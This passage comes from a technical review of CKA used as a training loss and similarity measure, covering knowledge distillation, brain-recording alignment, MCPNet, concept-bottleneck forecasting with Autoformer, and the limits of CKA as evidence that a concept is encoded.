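|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| CKA alone | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| CKA and teacher's outputs | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| CKA, teacher's outputs and labels | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Procrustes alone | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes and teacher's outputs | 51.0 | 63.4 | 79.1 |
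| Procrustes, teacher's outputs and labels | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |

Adding the CKA loss to training on labels and outputs raised scores by 0.5 points on CoLA and 0.7 on RTE, with no gain on MRPC. Procrustes did better than CKA on all three tasks when the student also learned from labels, but CKA did better on all three without them. Neither loss was useful alone, because a student can arrange the inputs like the teacher without learning which answer to give. In a second experiment, with a teacher of 13 billion parameters and a student of 1.3 billion, Procrustes led by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with reference answers.

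Theory gives a reason to expect Procrustes to transfer more. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate that when one principal component of a representation turns into noise, CKA falls in proportion to the square of that component's variance, whereas the cosine behind the Procrustes distance falls in proportion to the variance itself. Suppose a teacher has two components with variances 10 and 1, and a student has learned only the first. The Procrustes cosine is then 10/11, or 0.91, but CKA is already 100/101, or 0.99, so learning the second component would barely reduce a CKA loss.

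Bhattarai and colleagues make the stronger claim that a student can fail to match the teacher's geometry even when the CKA loss is zero. In their proof, they shrink the teacher's points slightly and shift them all in a new direction. CKA is designed to be unaffected by such changes, and the next layer could undo them, so this is hardly a failure of CKA.

Their synthetic test is more worrying. They trained student vectors to match 22,026 teacher vectors with twice as many dimensions, nearly all at right angles to one another. The CKA loss came close to zero, but the number of student vectors nearly at right angles dropped considerably. The small batches may account for part of the low loss, because in batches of 256, even unrelated random vectors with these dimensions would have a CKA score of about 0.73.

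### Alignment to brain recordings

The target can also be a matrix of brain recordings, with one row per image and one column per recording site. The loss then trains a layer to match the brain region's pattern of similarities between images. In 2022, Dapello and coworkers aligned a model with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. According to the title of their paper, cited in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024), this made the model's behaviour more like that of humans and improved its adversarial robustness, its resistance to small image changes designed to cause errors.

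Those benefits don't show which parts of the brain's activity the model acquired. Cloos and colleagues examined this without a network. They started with a matrix of random noise and adjusted its entries directly to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys. At intervals, they measured how well a linear classifier could decode the experiment's variables from the matrix, such as whether the animal was supposed to attend to colour or motion.

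During optimisation, the noise matrix first acquired the strongest principal component of the recordings. It acquired the weaker components much later when optimised for CKA than for a Procrustes score. With recordings from the frontal eye field, a region involved in directing gaze, the attended feature was still harder to decode from the optimised matrix than from the real recordings, even when CKA was near 1.

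No single threshold marked a good score in all five datasets. When Cloos and colleagues optimised CKA and the Procrustes score together on the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa. Similarly, if a concept target has several columns and the first carries most of the variance, a network could reach a low CKA loss while learning little about the others.

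### Guiding a network that trains badly

In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam and colleagues used the loss to help networks whose design doesn't suit their task. A guide network with a better design processes the same batch, and its layers serve as targets for layers at similar depths in the network being trained. The total loss is the task loss plus the sum of 1 minus CKA over all matched layers, with no weight $w$. The guide's weights, which were trained beforehand in some runs and random in others, never change.

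| Network and task | Alone | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer fully connected, images | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| 3-layer fully connected, images | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional without skip connections, images | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent, copying a sequence | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, odd or even number of ones | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
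| Recurrent, predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

In the image results, an answer is correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses from a thousand classes. Even with help, the 50-layer network remained a poor classifier, but its loss on new images no longer rose while its training loss fell.

The last column matters most for interpreting a CKA loss. An untrained guide has learned nothing about the classes and got only 0.2% of the images right on its own, yet imitating it helped in four of the six cases. Its similarity matrices still reflect how its design groups the inputs, and Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that the other network acquires this grouping. Better performance after training with a CKA loss is therefore not evidence that the target's *learned* content was useful. For a concept target, a good control would be training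 a second network on the same target with its rows shuffled.

The guide also helped when it was used only at the start of training. Subramaniam and colleagues removed it from the 50-layer network after 150 steps, which at 256 images per step is about 3% of one pass through the training set, and the network still did not overfit. They suggest that the guide had moved the weights to a better starting point, and that it might be possible to reach the same point without a guide.

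### MCPNet: lowering the score to keep concepts apart

Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024), in *MCPNet*, minimise CKA instead of maximising it. Their image classifier has no list of concepts to learn. Instead, they divide a layer's channels into segments, usually of 32 channels each, and treat each segment as one concept. To discourage segments from learning the same thing, such as edges, the loss includes the average CKA between pairs of segments in each layer, computed with the unbiased estimate of HSIC. The gradient changes both segments in a pair, because neither is a fixed target.

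To find what a segment represents, Wang and colleagues take its strongest direction over the whole training set and look at the images that match this direction best. The classifier measures how strongly an image matches each segment's direction, then picks the class whose average pattern of matches is closest to the image's own. A second loss makes these patterns similar within a class and different between classes.

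On Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, accuracy was 44.9% with the CKA loss alone, 94.2% with the second loss alone, and 93.9% with both. Adding the CKA loss to the second loss thus lowered accuracy slightly, but the segments duplicated one another less. On animals it had not seen in training, the full method reached 73.8% with five example images per new class, compared with 60.6% for an ordinary network that used the same matching rule.

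A low CKA between two segments does not make either one a concept that people would recognise. Wang and colleagues judged each segment's meaning by looking at its best-matching images, and found no meaning in some segments. The unbiased estimate can also fall below zero, so training can keep lowering it after two segments are no more alike than chance. Training parts of a network toward concepts named in advance requires the original form of the loss, with the concept as its fixed target.

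## 2024 to 2025: training parts of a forecasting model toward named concepts

In 2024, van Sprang and colleagues chose two concepts before training and used a CKA loss to make one part of the forecasting network Autoformer similar to the first concept and another part similar to the second. Wang and colleagues had to work out after training what each segment of MCPNet represented.

The first of the study's several versions dates from October 2024. A poster from November 2025, *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2025), covers two more forecasting networks and an artificial time series. The latest version is a manuscript, *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2026). It reports the same forecasting errors on real data as the 2024 version,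 but some CKA scores are higher and it describes one experiment differently.

### Concept bottleneck models

The design adapts the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and coworkers proposed in 2020. *What's in the Bottle*, a survey from 2026, describes two stages. The network first predicts a set of concepts that people understand, and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. For a photograph of a bird, the first stage might output the wing colour and the beak shape, and the second stage would pick the species from them. With $g$ and $f$ for the two stages, $c_j$ for the concept labels and $y$ for the correct answer, one way to train both stages together is to minimise

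$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}}\bigl(f(g(x)),\,y\bigr) + \lambda\sum_j \mathcal L_{\text{concept}}\bigl(g_j(x),\,c_j\bigr).$$

Each output of the first stage has a name and a scale. If the network predicts the wrong wing colour, a person can correct that one value and rerun the second stage.

This has two drawbacks. Someone has to label the concepts in the training data, and the concepts may leave out information that the task needs, which lowers accuracy. With time series, it is also hard to say what the concepts should be, because an electricity curve has no obvious parts like a bird's wings and beak.

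Van Sprang and colleagues kept the bottleneck but dropped the concept predictions. Their CKA loss makes a group of activations similar to a concept without requiring any unit to output the concept's value. A user therefore cannot set the hour to 15:00 directly, which Koh's design would allow, and must instead copy in activations from another run or first train a probe to find the right direction.

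### Two concepts and a free component

Autoformer's encoder processes past readings, and its decoder produces the forecast. Each reading comes with four numbers that give its hour, day of the week, day of the month and day of the year. Van Sprang and colleagues used three encoder layers and made the second the bottleneck. Each encoder layer consists of an attention block, whose heads combine information from different time steps, followed by a feed-forward block.

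They built the bottleneck in two ways. In the attention version, its three components are three attention heads. In the feed-forward version, they are three slices of the feed-forward block's output. The components have the same roles in both:

| Component | Target of the CKA loss |
|---|---|
| First | output of a linear autoregressive (AR) model fitted to the same training data |
| Second | hour of the day, as a single number |
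| Third (free component) | none |

Normally, each block's input is also added to its output. If $S$ is the input of the feed-forward block, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathrm{FF}(S)+S),$$

where LayerNorm rescales the activations. The added $S$ is called a residual connection. It would defeat the purpose of the bottleneck, because $S$ could carry any information to the next layer whatever the three slices contained. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore removed it around the bottleneck, which leaves $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathrm{FF}(S))$. The free component is meant to restore some of the lost information, but in a place where researchers can inspect it.

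The bottleneck restricts only the encoder. The network also takes the timestamps of the hours it forecasts, and in Autoformer's standard design the decoder gets the second half of the input readings directly. Part of a forecast can therefore come from information that never passed through the three components.

The training loss combines the mean squared error (MSE) of the forecast with the average CKA of the two components that have targets:

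$$\mathcal L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{AR}}+\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{hour}}}{2}\right).$$

This is the previous section's loss with $w = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, up to a constant factor. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.3$. At that setting, raising one of the two scores by 0.1 lowers the loss as much as reducing the MSE by 0.021. That reduction is about a tenth of the MSE on the electricity data, but less than 1% on the illness data, where the MSE is about 3.6. The same $\alpha$ therefore gives the concepts much more influence on some datasets than on others.

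Van Sprang and colleagues used six datasets, covering electricity consumption, road traffic, weather, influenza-like illness, exchange rates and the condition of electrical transformers (ETT). The network forecast the next 96 time steps, or 24 for illness. They trained each version five times with different random seeds, in batches of 32.

### A test with three known waves

The 2026 version adds a test in which the right concepts are known, because the researchers built the series from them. It is the sum of three waves:

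$$f_1 = \sin(2\pi t),\qquad f_2 = \tfrac12\sin\left(4\pi t+\tfrac{\pi}{4}\right),\qquad f_3 = \tfrac14\sin\left(6\pi t+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each wave was the target for one attention head in the bottleneck, with $\alpha = 0.8$.

These scores need a baseline, which we can calculate here. The waves are uncorrelated over whole periods, so the linear CKA between the raw series and each wave equals that wave's share of the variance.

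| | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw series (calculated) | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Heads in the first encoder layer | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Bottleneck head trained on that wave | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

The raw series scores nearly as high on $f_1$ as the first layer, so the layer's 0.78 is weak evidence that it has learned $f_1$. The loss has its clearest effect on $f_2$, where the trained head scores 0.97 and the raw series 0.18.

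The third head's score of 0.37 is fairly high given that more than half the variance of $f_3$ is noise. A head that reproduced the wave perfectly and ignored the noise would score only 0.44.

Van Sprang and colleagues report that the network also forecast the series well, with an MSE of 0.36 ± 0.17. That description seems generous, since the noise alone would cause an error of only about 0.04, or 0.06 if they first rescaled the series to a variance of 1. Lower values of $\alpha$ gave slightly worse forecasts, so the concept loss may have helped. But these concepts were the exact components of the series, which is rarely true of concepts that people choose for real data.

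### Scores on the electricity data

The electricity data contain the hourly consumption of 321 customers from 2012 to 2014. The last column gives the highest score of any component in a network without a bottleneck.

| Target | Attention, 2024 | Feed-forward, 2024 | Feed-forward, 2026 | No bottleneck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Hour of the day | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

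The loss worked as intended. A score of 0.99 guarantees an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 for predicting the hour from the component on these inputs, although an eighth of the component's variance could still lie in an unrelated direction. Because the hour was coded as a single number, the component learned a representation of time that jumps at midnight.

The AR target may be harder to match because it has more dimensions. The component needs only one direction to match the hour. If the AR target included the AR model's output for all 321 customers, the component would have to reproduce many directions in the right proportions.

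All these scores come from three batches of 32 test examples. A score of 0.99 against a single column is very unlikely to occur by chance, even in a sample this small. The lower scores are harder to judge without a shuffled baseline, especially because electricity use follows a daily cycle.

In the 2026 version, the free component has no target, but it scores 0.45 against the hour and 0.30 against the AR model. People use less electricity at night, so the component could have picked up the daily cycle from the readings alone. The scores therefore don't necessarily mean that information about the clock has leaked into it.

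The two targets overlap for the same reason. The hour component matches its own target almost perfectly and scores 0.34 against the AR model. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and angles satisfy the triangle inequality, so the two targets must score between about 0.2 and 0.5 against each other. A component that encodes the hour must therefore have some similarity to the AR model.

### Forecasting errors

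The next table gives the MSE for bottlenecks with a free component. "No bottleneck" is an Autoformer of similar size that van Sprang and colleagues trained, and "original" is the result that Autoformer's developers published.

| Dataset | Attention | Feed-forward | No bottleneck | Original | AR model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.642 | 0.393 (doubtful) | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.420 |
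| Weather | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.266 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.586 | 3.661 | 3.405 | 3.483 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rate | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| ETT | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

According to the 2026 version, a bottleneck model beats the original on traffic, exchange rates and ETT, and stays within 5% of it on the other three datasets. This holds only if one takes the better of the two bottlenecks for each dataset. On electricity, for example, the attention bottleneck's error is 15% higher than the original's.

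The network of similar size is also a fairer comparison than the original, which had only two encoder layers. Against that network, the feed-forward version did about equally well on weather and exchange rates. Its error was 12% higher on ETT, which is several times the variation between seeds on that dataset. On illness its error was 8% higher, which is within the variation between seeds there.

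Two values in the table could mislead. The first is the error of 0.280 for electricity without a bottleneck, which makes both bottlenecks look like an improvement. *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* reports a standard deviation of 0.165 over five runs in its detailed results. This is consistent with four runs with errors near 0.2 and one near 0.6. A second set of runs without a bottleneck averaged 0.202 ± 0.006, so the apparent improvement probably comes from a single bad run.

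The other is the feed-forward version's mean squared error (MSE) on traffic. The printed value, 0.393 ± 0.013, is identical to the attention version's mean absolute error (MAE) in the next column. Someone probably copied the wrong cell, and the same number appears in both 2024 and 2026. The same network without a free component has an MSE of 0.627. The feed-forward version's MAE also suggests a mistake, since it is only 3% lower than without a bottleneck, while the printed MSE is 37% lower. If the true MSE is near 0.62, the bottleneck no longer clearly improves forecasts on traffic.

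Excluding that cell, the AR model had the lowest MSE on five of the six datasets. Its error on weather is about 45 times lower than that of any Autoformer. A gap this large may mean the models had different tasks, since forecasting only the next reading, or only one of the 21 weather variables, would be much easier. If the figures are comparable, anyone who wants an interpretable forecast for these datasets could use the AR model by itself. Training a component of Autoformer to resemble the AR model did not bring Autoformer close to the AR model's accuracy.

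Removing the free component also made little difference to the feed-forward version. Its error went from 0.207 to 0.206 on electricity and from 0.155 to 0.158 on exchange rates, and stayed at 0.174 on ETT. The two concepts may contain most of what the forecast needs from the encoder. The small change could also be due to the decoder's direct access to past readings, or to extra information in the two components that have targets.

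### Changing the weight of the concepts

In an appendix to the 2024 version, van Sprang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for the feed-forward bottleneck on the electricity data.

| $\alpha$ | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.199 ± 0.004 | 0.315 ± 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.207 ± 0.005 | 0.320 ± 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 ± 0.006 | 0.314 ± 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.199 ± 0.002 | 0.313 ± 0.002 |
| 1 | 1.177 ± 0.027 | 0.876 ± 0.010 |

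At $\alpha = 0$, the model has no residual connection and no concept loss. Its error is about the same as an ordinary Autoformer's, so removing the connection didn't make the forecasts worse on this dataset. Adding the concept loss, even at $\alpha = 0.7$, neither worsened nor improved them, so the low errors are no evidence that the network benefits from the two concepts. A sweep on ETT would have been more informative, because the bottleneck did raise the error there.

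At $\alpha = 1$ the loss does not include the forecasting error, so the decoder gets no gradient and keeps its random initial weights. This is why the forecasts are useless.

The bottleneck's CKA scores rose with $\alpha$ up to 0.5 and then levelled off. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that perfect similarity to some concepts may be unattainable. The gradient of the CKA loss shrinks near a score of 1, which could partly explain the plateau for the hour concept, but not for the AR model, whose score was well below 1.

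### The timestamp experiment

A high CKA score shows that a component resembles the hour, but not that the forecast depends on it. To find out, van Sprang and colleagues used activation patching, an intervention that copies activations from one run of a network into another. They did this with the electricity data:

1. Run the trained network with the correct timestamps and save the activations of the hour component.
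2. Delay the input timestamps by 1 to 23 hours, leave the electricity readings as they are, and run the network again. The forecasts get worse because the clock is wrong.
3. Repeat the run with the wrong timestamps, but replace the activations of the hour component with the saved ones. The other two components still work from the wrong time.
4. Compare the forecasting errors of the three runs.

In the feed-forward version, the replacement improved the forecast at every shift and brought the error close to its original level. In the attention version, it made the forecasts worse at small shifts, according to the 2024 text. The 2026 text no longer mentions this, and its caption for both versions says the intervention restores the original performance "almost perfectly".

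The feed-forward result is the strongest evidence in the study. Replacing all three components would have restored the encoder's entire output, the best possible correction in this layer. Correcting only the hour component worked nearly as well, which shows something no CKA score could have shown: almost all of the encoder's use of the timestamps goes through the component intended for it. If the wrong time had also reached the forecast through the AR component or the free component, much of the error would have remained.

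The scores did not predict which version would pass. In the 2024 results, the attention head scored 0.99 for similarity to the hour and the feed-forward slice scored only 0.77, yet the intervention worked better on the slice.

Van Sprang and colleagues suspect that attention heads represent time in a more complex way. More specifically, the other two heads may also encode the timestamps, in which case the replacement would leave one head with the correct hour and the others with the wrong one. When the timestamps are off by only an hour, that contradiction could do more harm than the original error.

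The experiment also cannot detect whether the hour component encodes information from the electricity readings. Both runs use the same readings, so the replacement changes only the activations that depend on the timestamps. If the component also encoded yesterday's consumption, the saved activations would contain the same values for it and the result would not change.

The 2026 version goes further and concludes that the bottleneck is the only encoder layer where the network uses the hour. This doesn't follow, because the first layer has to pass the timestamps to the bottleneck, and the third layer works from the bottleneck's output, so correcting the bottleneck also corrects everything after it. One part of the third layer also scores 0.86 against the hour.

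The method is useful for testing what the component does, but it has little practical use for repairing forecasts. It needs the correct timestamps for the first run, and anyone who has those can give them to the network directly.

### Missing controls

The most important missing comparison is the same intervention on a network trained with $\alpha = 0$, where no slice is trained toward a concept. One of the three slices might still encode the hour. If replacing that slice's activations restored the forecast just as well, the CKA loss would not explain why the hour is encoded in a single slice.

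A second control would replace the activations of the AR component or the free component instead. Neither replacement should help much if only the hour component carries the timestamps. It would also be useful to train a network toward a false clock that starts at a random hour each day. The component might get a high CKA score for this target too, but the forecast should not depend on it.

The experiment measures only how much of the damage the correct activations undo. A more demanding test would start from a run with the correct time, insert activations from a run with the time set three hours ahead, and check whether the forecast changes as it does when the whole network receives that wrong time. The AR component had no intervention, so the only evidence that the forecast uses it as intended is its score and some plots.

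To make those plots, van Sprang and colleagues set two of the three components to zero and ran the decoder on the remaining one, a method known as the Decoder Lens. The AR component gave a smooth periodic forecast much like the AR model's, the hour component gave a daily cycle, and the free component gave rapid fluctuations. But the decoder also receives timestamps and past readings directly, so it might produce a daily cycle without any input from the encoder. Comparing these curves with a plot made with all three components set to zero would show how much of each curve comes from its component.

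### Other ways to train toward concepts

Concept whitening, which Chen and coworkers proposed in 2020 for image networks, gives each concept an axis instead of a group of units. It first transforms a layer's activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Then it rotates them so that example images of each concept have high values along that concept's axis. The remaining axes stay free for other information.

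CKA is a poor way to check whether this has worked, because whitening gives every direction equal variance. A yes/no concept that coincides exactly with one of 512 axes would have a CKA of only 0.04, and a CKA loss would shrink the other 511 axes. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore could not sensibly have applied a CKA loss to the whole bottleneck with the hour as the only target. Splitting the layer into components let them limit the shrinking to one part.

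Concept Distillation, from Gupta and coworkers in 2023, changes how much a network's output depends on a concept. It uses a concept vector, which is the direction that best separates the activations for examples of the concept from those for other inputs. Let $v$ be this vector and $g$ the gradient of a loss with respect to the layer's activations. To make a network ignore a concept, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, training lowers

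$$\frac{|v^{\top}g|}{\|v\|\,\|g\|}.$$

When this is zero, a small change along the concept vector has no effect on that loss, even if the concept is still perfectly decodable from the layer. The CKA loss controls what a component encodes and leaves its use to the task loss, which is why van Sprang and colleagues needed a separate intervention to test it. (The "distillation" in the name refers to learning the concept in a larger teacher network and transferring it to a student.)

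*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines which layers of trained models encode which concepts, and whether a linear method can recover them. Van Sprang and colleagues mention two concept bottlenecks from 2025 that followed their first version. One learns its concepts by masking parts of the input, and the other uses a small set of concepts from physics. They know of no earlier concept bottleneck built with CKA. Their 2026 manuscript is the main recent example of a CKA loss with named concepts as targets.

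## 2024 to 2026: whether a high score shows that a concept is encoded

In the forecasting model of the previous section, the component that van Sprang and colleagues trained toward the hour of the day reached a CKA of 0.99. The claim that this component encodes the hour could mean four different things.

| Claim about the component | What a high CKA score shows |
|---|---|
| It arranges the inputs much as the hour does | This is what the score measures |
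| A linear predictor can recover the hour from it | True on the inputs tested, if the concept has one column |
| It contains nothing except the hour | True only if the score is exactly 1 |
| The forecast depends on it | Nothing |

CKA cannot test whether a network uses a concept, because it is computed only from the activations and the concept. If every weight after the component were set to zero, the component would no longer affect the forecast, but its CKA score would still be 0.99. Most research since 2024 instead concerns what a predictor can recover from a representation and what else the representation contains.

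### CKA as agreement between readouts

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) make the best case for treating CKA as evidence of decodability. They prove that linear CKA is a normalised average of how well the linear readouts of two representations agree.

A readout is a weighted sum of a layer's units that tries to reproduce some target. Let $X$ be a representation of $n$ inputs with centered columns, and let $z$ be a vector with one target value per input. To get the weights $w$, maximise

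$$\frac1n z^{\top}Xw - \frac b2\|w\|^2.$$

The first term is large when the readout $Xw$ rises and falls with the target, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w = X^{\top}z/(nb)$, so the readout is

$$Xw = \frac{1}{nb}XX^{\top}z = \frac{1}{nb}Kz.$$

Multiplying a target $z$ by the similarity matrix $K$ therefore gives the readout of that target, up to a constant. For a second representation $Y$ with similarity matrix $L$, the readout is $Lz/(nb)$. The dot product of the two readouts is proportional to $z^{\top}KLz$, which is large when the readouts agree.

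Now average over many targets. If the target values of different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then $\mathrm E[zz^{\top}] = I$, and the average of $z^{\top}KLz$ is $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$. Dividing by the same averages for each representation with itself gives

$$\frac{\mathrm E\langle Kz, Lz\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathrm E\|Kz\|^2\;\mathrm E\|Lz\|^2}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\|K\|_F\|L\|_F} = \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y).$$

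The constant $b$ cancels, so if two layers have a high CKA, a later layer that reads from either one with modest weights will, on average, get much the same signal.

CKA favours strong directions because the penalty discourages the large weights needed to read a faint signal at full strength. Harvey and colleagues show that penalising the size of the readout's output instead of its weights gives the average squared canonical correlation, which counts all directions equally.

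The CKA readout is the limit of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, as the penalty becomes very heavy. Unlike an ordinary ridge regression probe, it does not adjust for how much the activations vary in each direction. For a yes/no concept with equal numbers of each label, its weights point from the average activations of one class to those of the other, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) also find in *Concept Activation Vectors*.

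### Why the average can miss one concept

The average includes targets that nobody would call concepts, such as the result of a coin toss for each input, which satisfies the condition $\mathrm E[zz^{\top}] = I$. It therefore gives no special weight to targets like the hour, which changes gradually from one reading to the next. Agreement between two readouts also doesn't show that they are accurate, because both can be far from the target.

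Suppose two networks both represent a property $p$ at scale 1. The first also represents a concept $y$ at scale 0.3, while the second represents another property $q$ at that scale instead. If $p$, $y$ and $q$ are uncorrelated, the CKA between the networks is $1/1.0081$, or 0.992. But the second network's readout for $y$ is zero for every input.

Harvey and colleagues give a way to find such cases. Among all targets of length 1, the highest and lowest values of the agreement are, up to a constant, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $(KL+LK)/2$. In this example, $p$ gives the highest agreement, and the agreement on $y$ is zero.

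They also suggest weighting the tasks. For any distribution of targets, the average agreement is proportional to

$$\mathrm{tr}(K K_z L), \qquad K_z = \mathrm E[zz^{\top}].$$

One choice of $K_z$ favours smooth targets, which have similar values for similar inputs. Harvey and colleagues outline this in an appendix and leave a full study for later. In the extreme case, the only task is the concept itself. If we normalise as before, with $y$ as both the second representation and the target, the score becomes

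$$\frac{y^{\top}Ky}{\|Ky\|\,\|y\|} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i r_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2r_i^2}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component of the representation and $r_i$ is that component's correlation with the concept. The numerator is the same as in CKA, but unrelated components no longer count in the denominator. A concept that lies entirely along one component scores 1, even if that component has only 1% of the variance.

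A concept can still get a lower score if it is spread over directions of high and low variance. If it lies half along a component with variance 1 and half along one with variance 0.1, it scores 0.77, although a linear predictor could recover it perfectly. At this point the measure is a heavily regularised probe. Anyone using weighted tasks also has to choose the weights before looking at the scores, because it would otherwise be easy to find weights that favour a preferred conclusion.

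### A score near 1 with information missing

When Cloos and colleagues adjusted random numbers to match recordings from the frontal eye field, as described earlier, CKA came close to 1 although the attended feature was still harder to decode than from the real recordings. That was one of five datasets, all from experiments on monkeys:

- two in which the animal had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots, with recordings from the prefrontal cortex in one and the frontal eye field in the other;
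- one on reaching in eight directions;
- one on eight categories of objects;
- one on telling textures from noise.

For each dataset, they checked what score the adjusted numbers, or synthetic data, had to reach before a classifier could recover most of the information in the recordings. On the prefrontal recordings, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six similarity measures. With one of these measures, the angular Procrustes score, 0.5 was enough on the prefrontal recordings, but the frontal eye field recordings required more than 0.8.

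The synthetic data were sometimes easier to decode than the recordings. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimisation had removed noise, but dropping weak principal components from the recordings did not reproduce the effect, so they left it unexplained.

They then replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance along each principal component. Optimising toward these gave almost the same curves. The order in which components appeared depended on how strong they were, whether or not they carried information about the task.

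A small calculation shows how much can be missing. Take a target with two uncorrelated directions, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.1. A representation that reproduces the first and omits the second scores

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}} = 0.995.$$

If the target has ten such weak directions, their combined variance equals that of the strong one, but a representation that omits all ten still scores 0.953.

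This does not contradict the earlier result that CKA is at most $R^2$, the share of a concept's variance that a linear predictor explains. That result applies to a concept with one column, whereas brain recordings have many. For a target with several columns, let $\mu_j$ be the variance along its $j$-th principal component, and $R_j^2$ the share of that component which a linear predictor can recover from the representation. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

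$$\mathrm{CKA}^2 \le \frac{\sum_j\mu_j^2R_j^2}{\sum_j\mu_j^2}.$$

A high score guarantees a high average $R_j^2$, but the average weights each direction by the square of its variance. In the two-direction example, the weak direction has a weight of about 1%, so its $R_j^2$ can be zero, meaning none of it is encoded, at any score up to 0.995.

A Procrustes comparison is stricter than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, their readouts must be close on average. The reverse holds only if the two similarity matrices differ along few directions. Linear regression can fail in the same way as CKA. Cloos and colleagues saw this when they optimised synthetic data to predict the frontal eye field recordings by ordinary regression, and the failure persisted for some settings of ridge regression with held-out conditions.

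### A score near 1 with information added

With a single concept column, the concept must be decodable if the score is high, but the representation can also contain other information. Let one unit carry the concept $y$ at scale 1 and another carry an unrelated yes/no property $z$ at scale 0.3. The score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.3^4}} = 0.996.$$

Dividing the second unit by 0.3 recovers $z$ exactly. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each unit lowers the score to 0.985, and the sign of the second unit still gives the right value of $z$ for 99.9% of inputs.

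The unrelated information can also be spread over many units. A hundred uncorrelated directions with a variance of 0.01 each have the same total variance as the concept. Half of the representation's variance is then unrelated to the concept, but the score is still 0.995. This is because the denominator of CKA squares the variances, so each low-variance direction barely lowers the score.

This is a serious gap for a concept bottleneck. A user who sees a component labelled "hour" with a score of 0.99 would assume that changing it changes only the network's representation of the time. But the component could also contain yesterday's electricity consumption at a lower amplitude, and a later layer could amplify that signal.

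### Why some concepts take up more variance

All of these examples depend on which information a network puts in its strong directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that the information that matters most for the network's outputs often doesn't end up there.

In their simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. The easy output repeated one of the inputs. The hard output indicated whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and each determined exactly one output, so they were equally important to the task. The network learned both perfectly and computed them correctly on new inputs.

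In the last hidden layer, however, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible. The variance the easy feature accounted for kept growing after the network had learned it, and grew most while the network was learning the hard feature.

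Part of the reason is that the network learned the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. It disappeared only when they also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of the hard feature. A network can compute a complicated feature through several intermediate steps, and those steps account for variance that is not aligned with the final answer.

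The same paper reports that common features took up more variance than rare ones, and that Transformers represented features more strongly when they had to output them earlier in a sequence. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed the pattern. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up by Lampinen and coworkers, cites other researchers who found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

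Two networks can therefore behave identically but get different scores against the same concept because they learned their tasks in a different order. The bias can also hide a difference in behaviour. Suppose one network learns both features and another learns only the easy one. If the hard feature has a tenth of the easy one's variance, the CKA between their last hidden layers is 0.995, even though the second network gets the hard output right only half the time.

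### Usable information and two regressions

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) starts from how well a limited family of predictors, such as all linear ones, can guess a concept from a representation. Let $\ell_0$ be the lowest average loss that any of these predictors can reach without the representation, and $\ell_1$ the lowest with it. The usable information about the concept is $\ell_0-\ell_1$. If the loss is squared error, dividing this difference by $\ell_0$ gives $R^2$.

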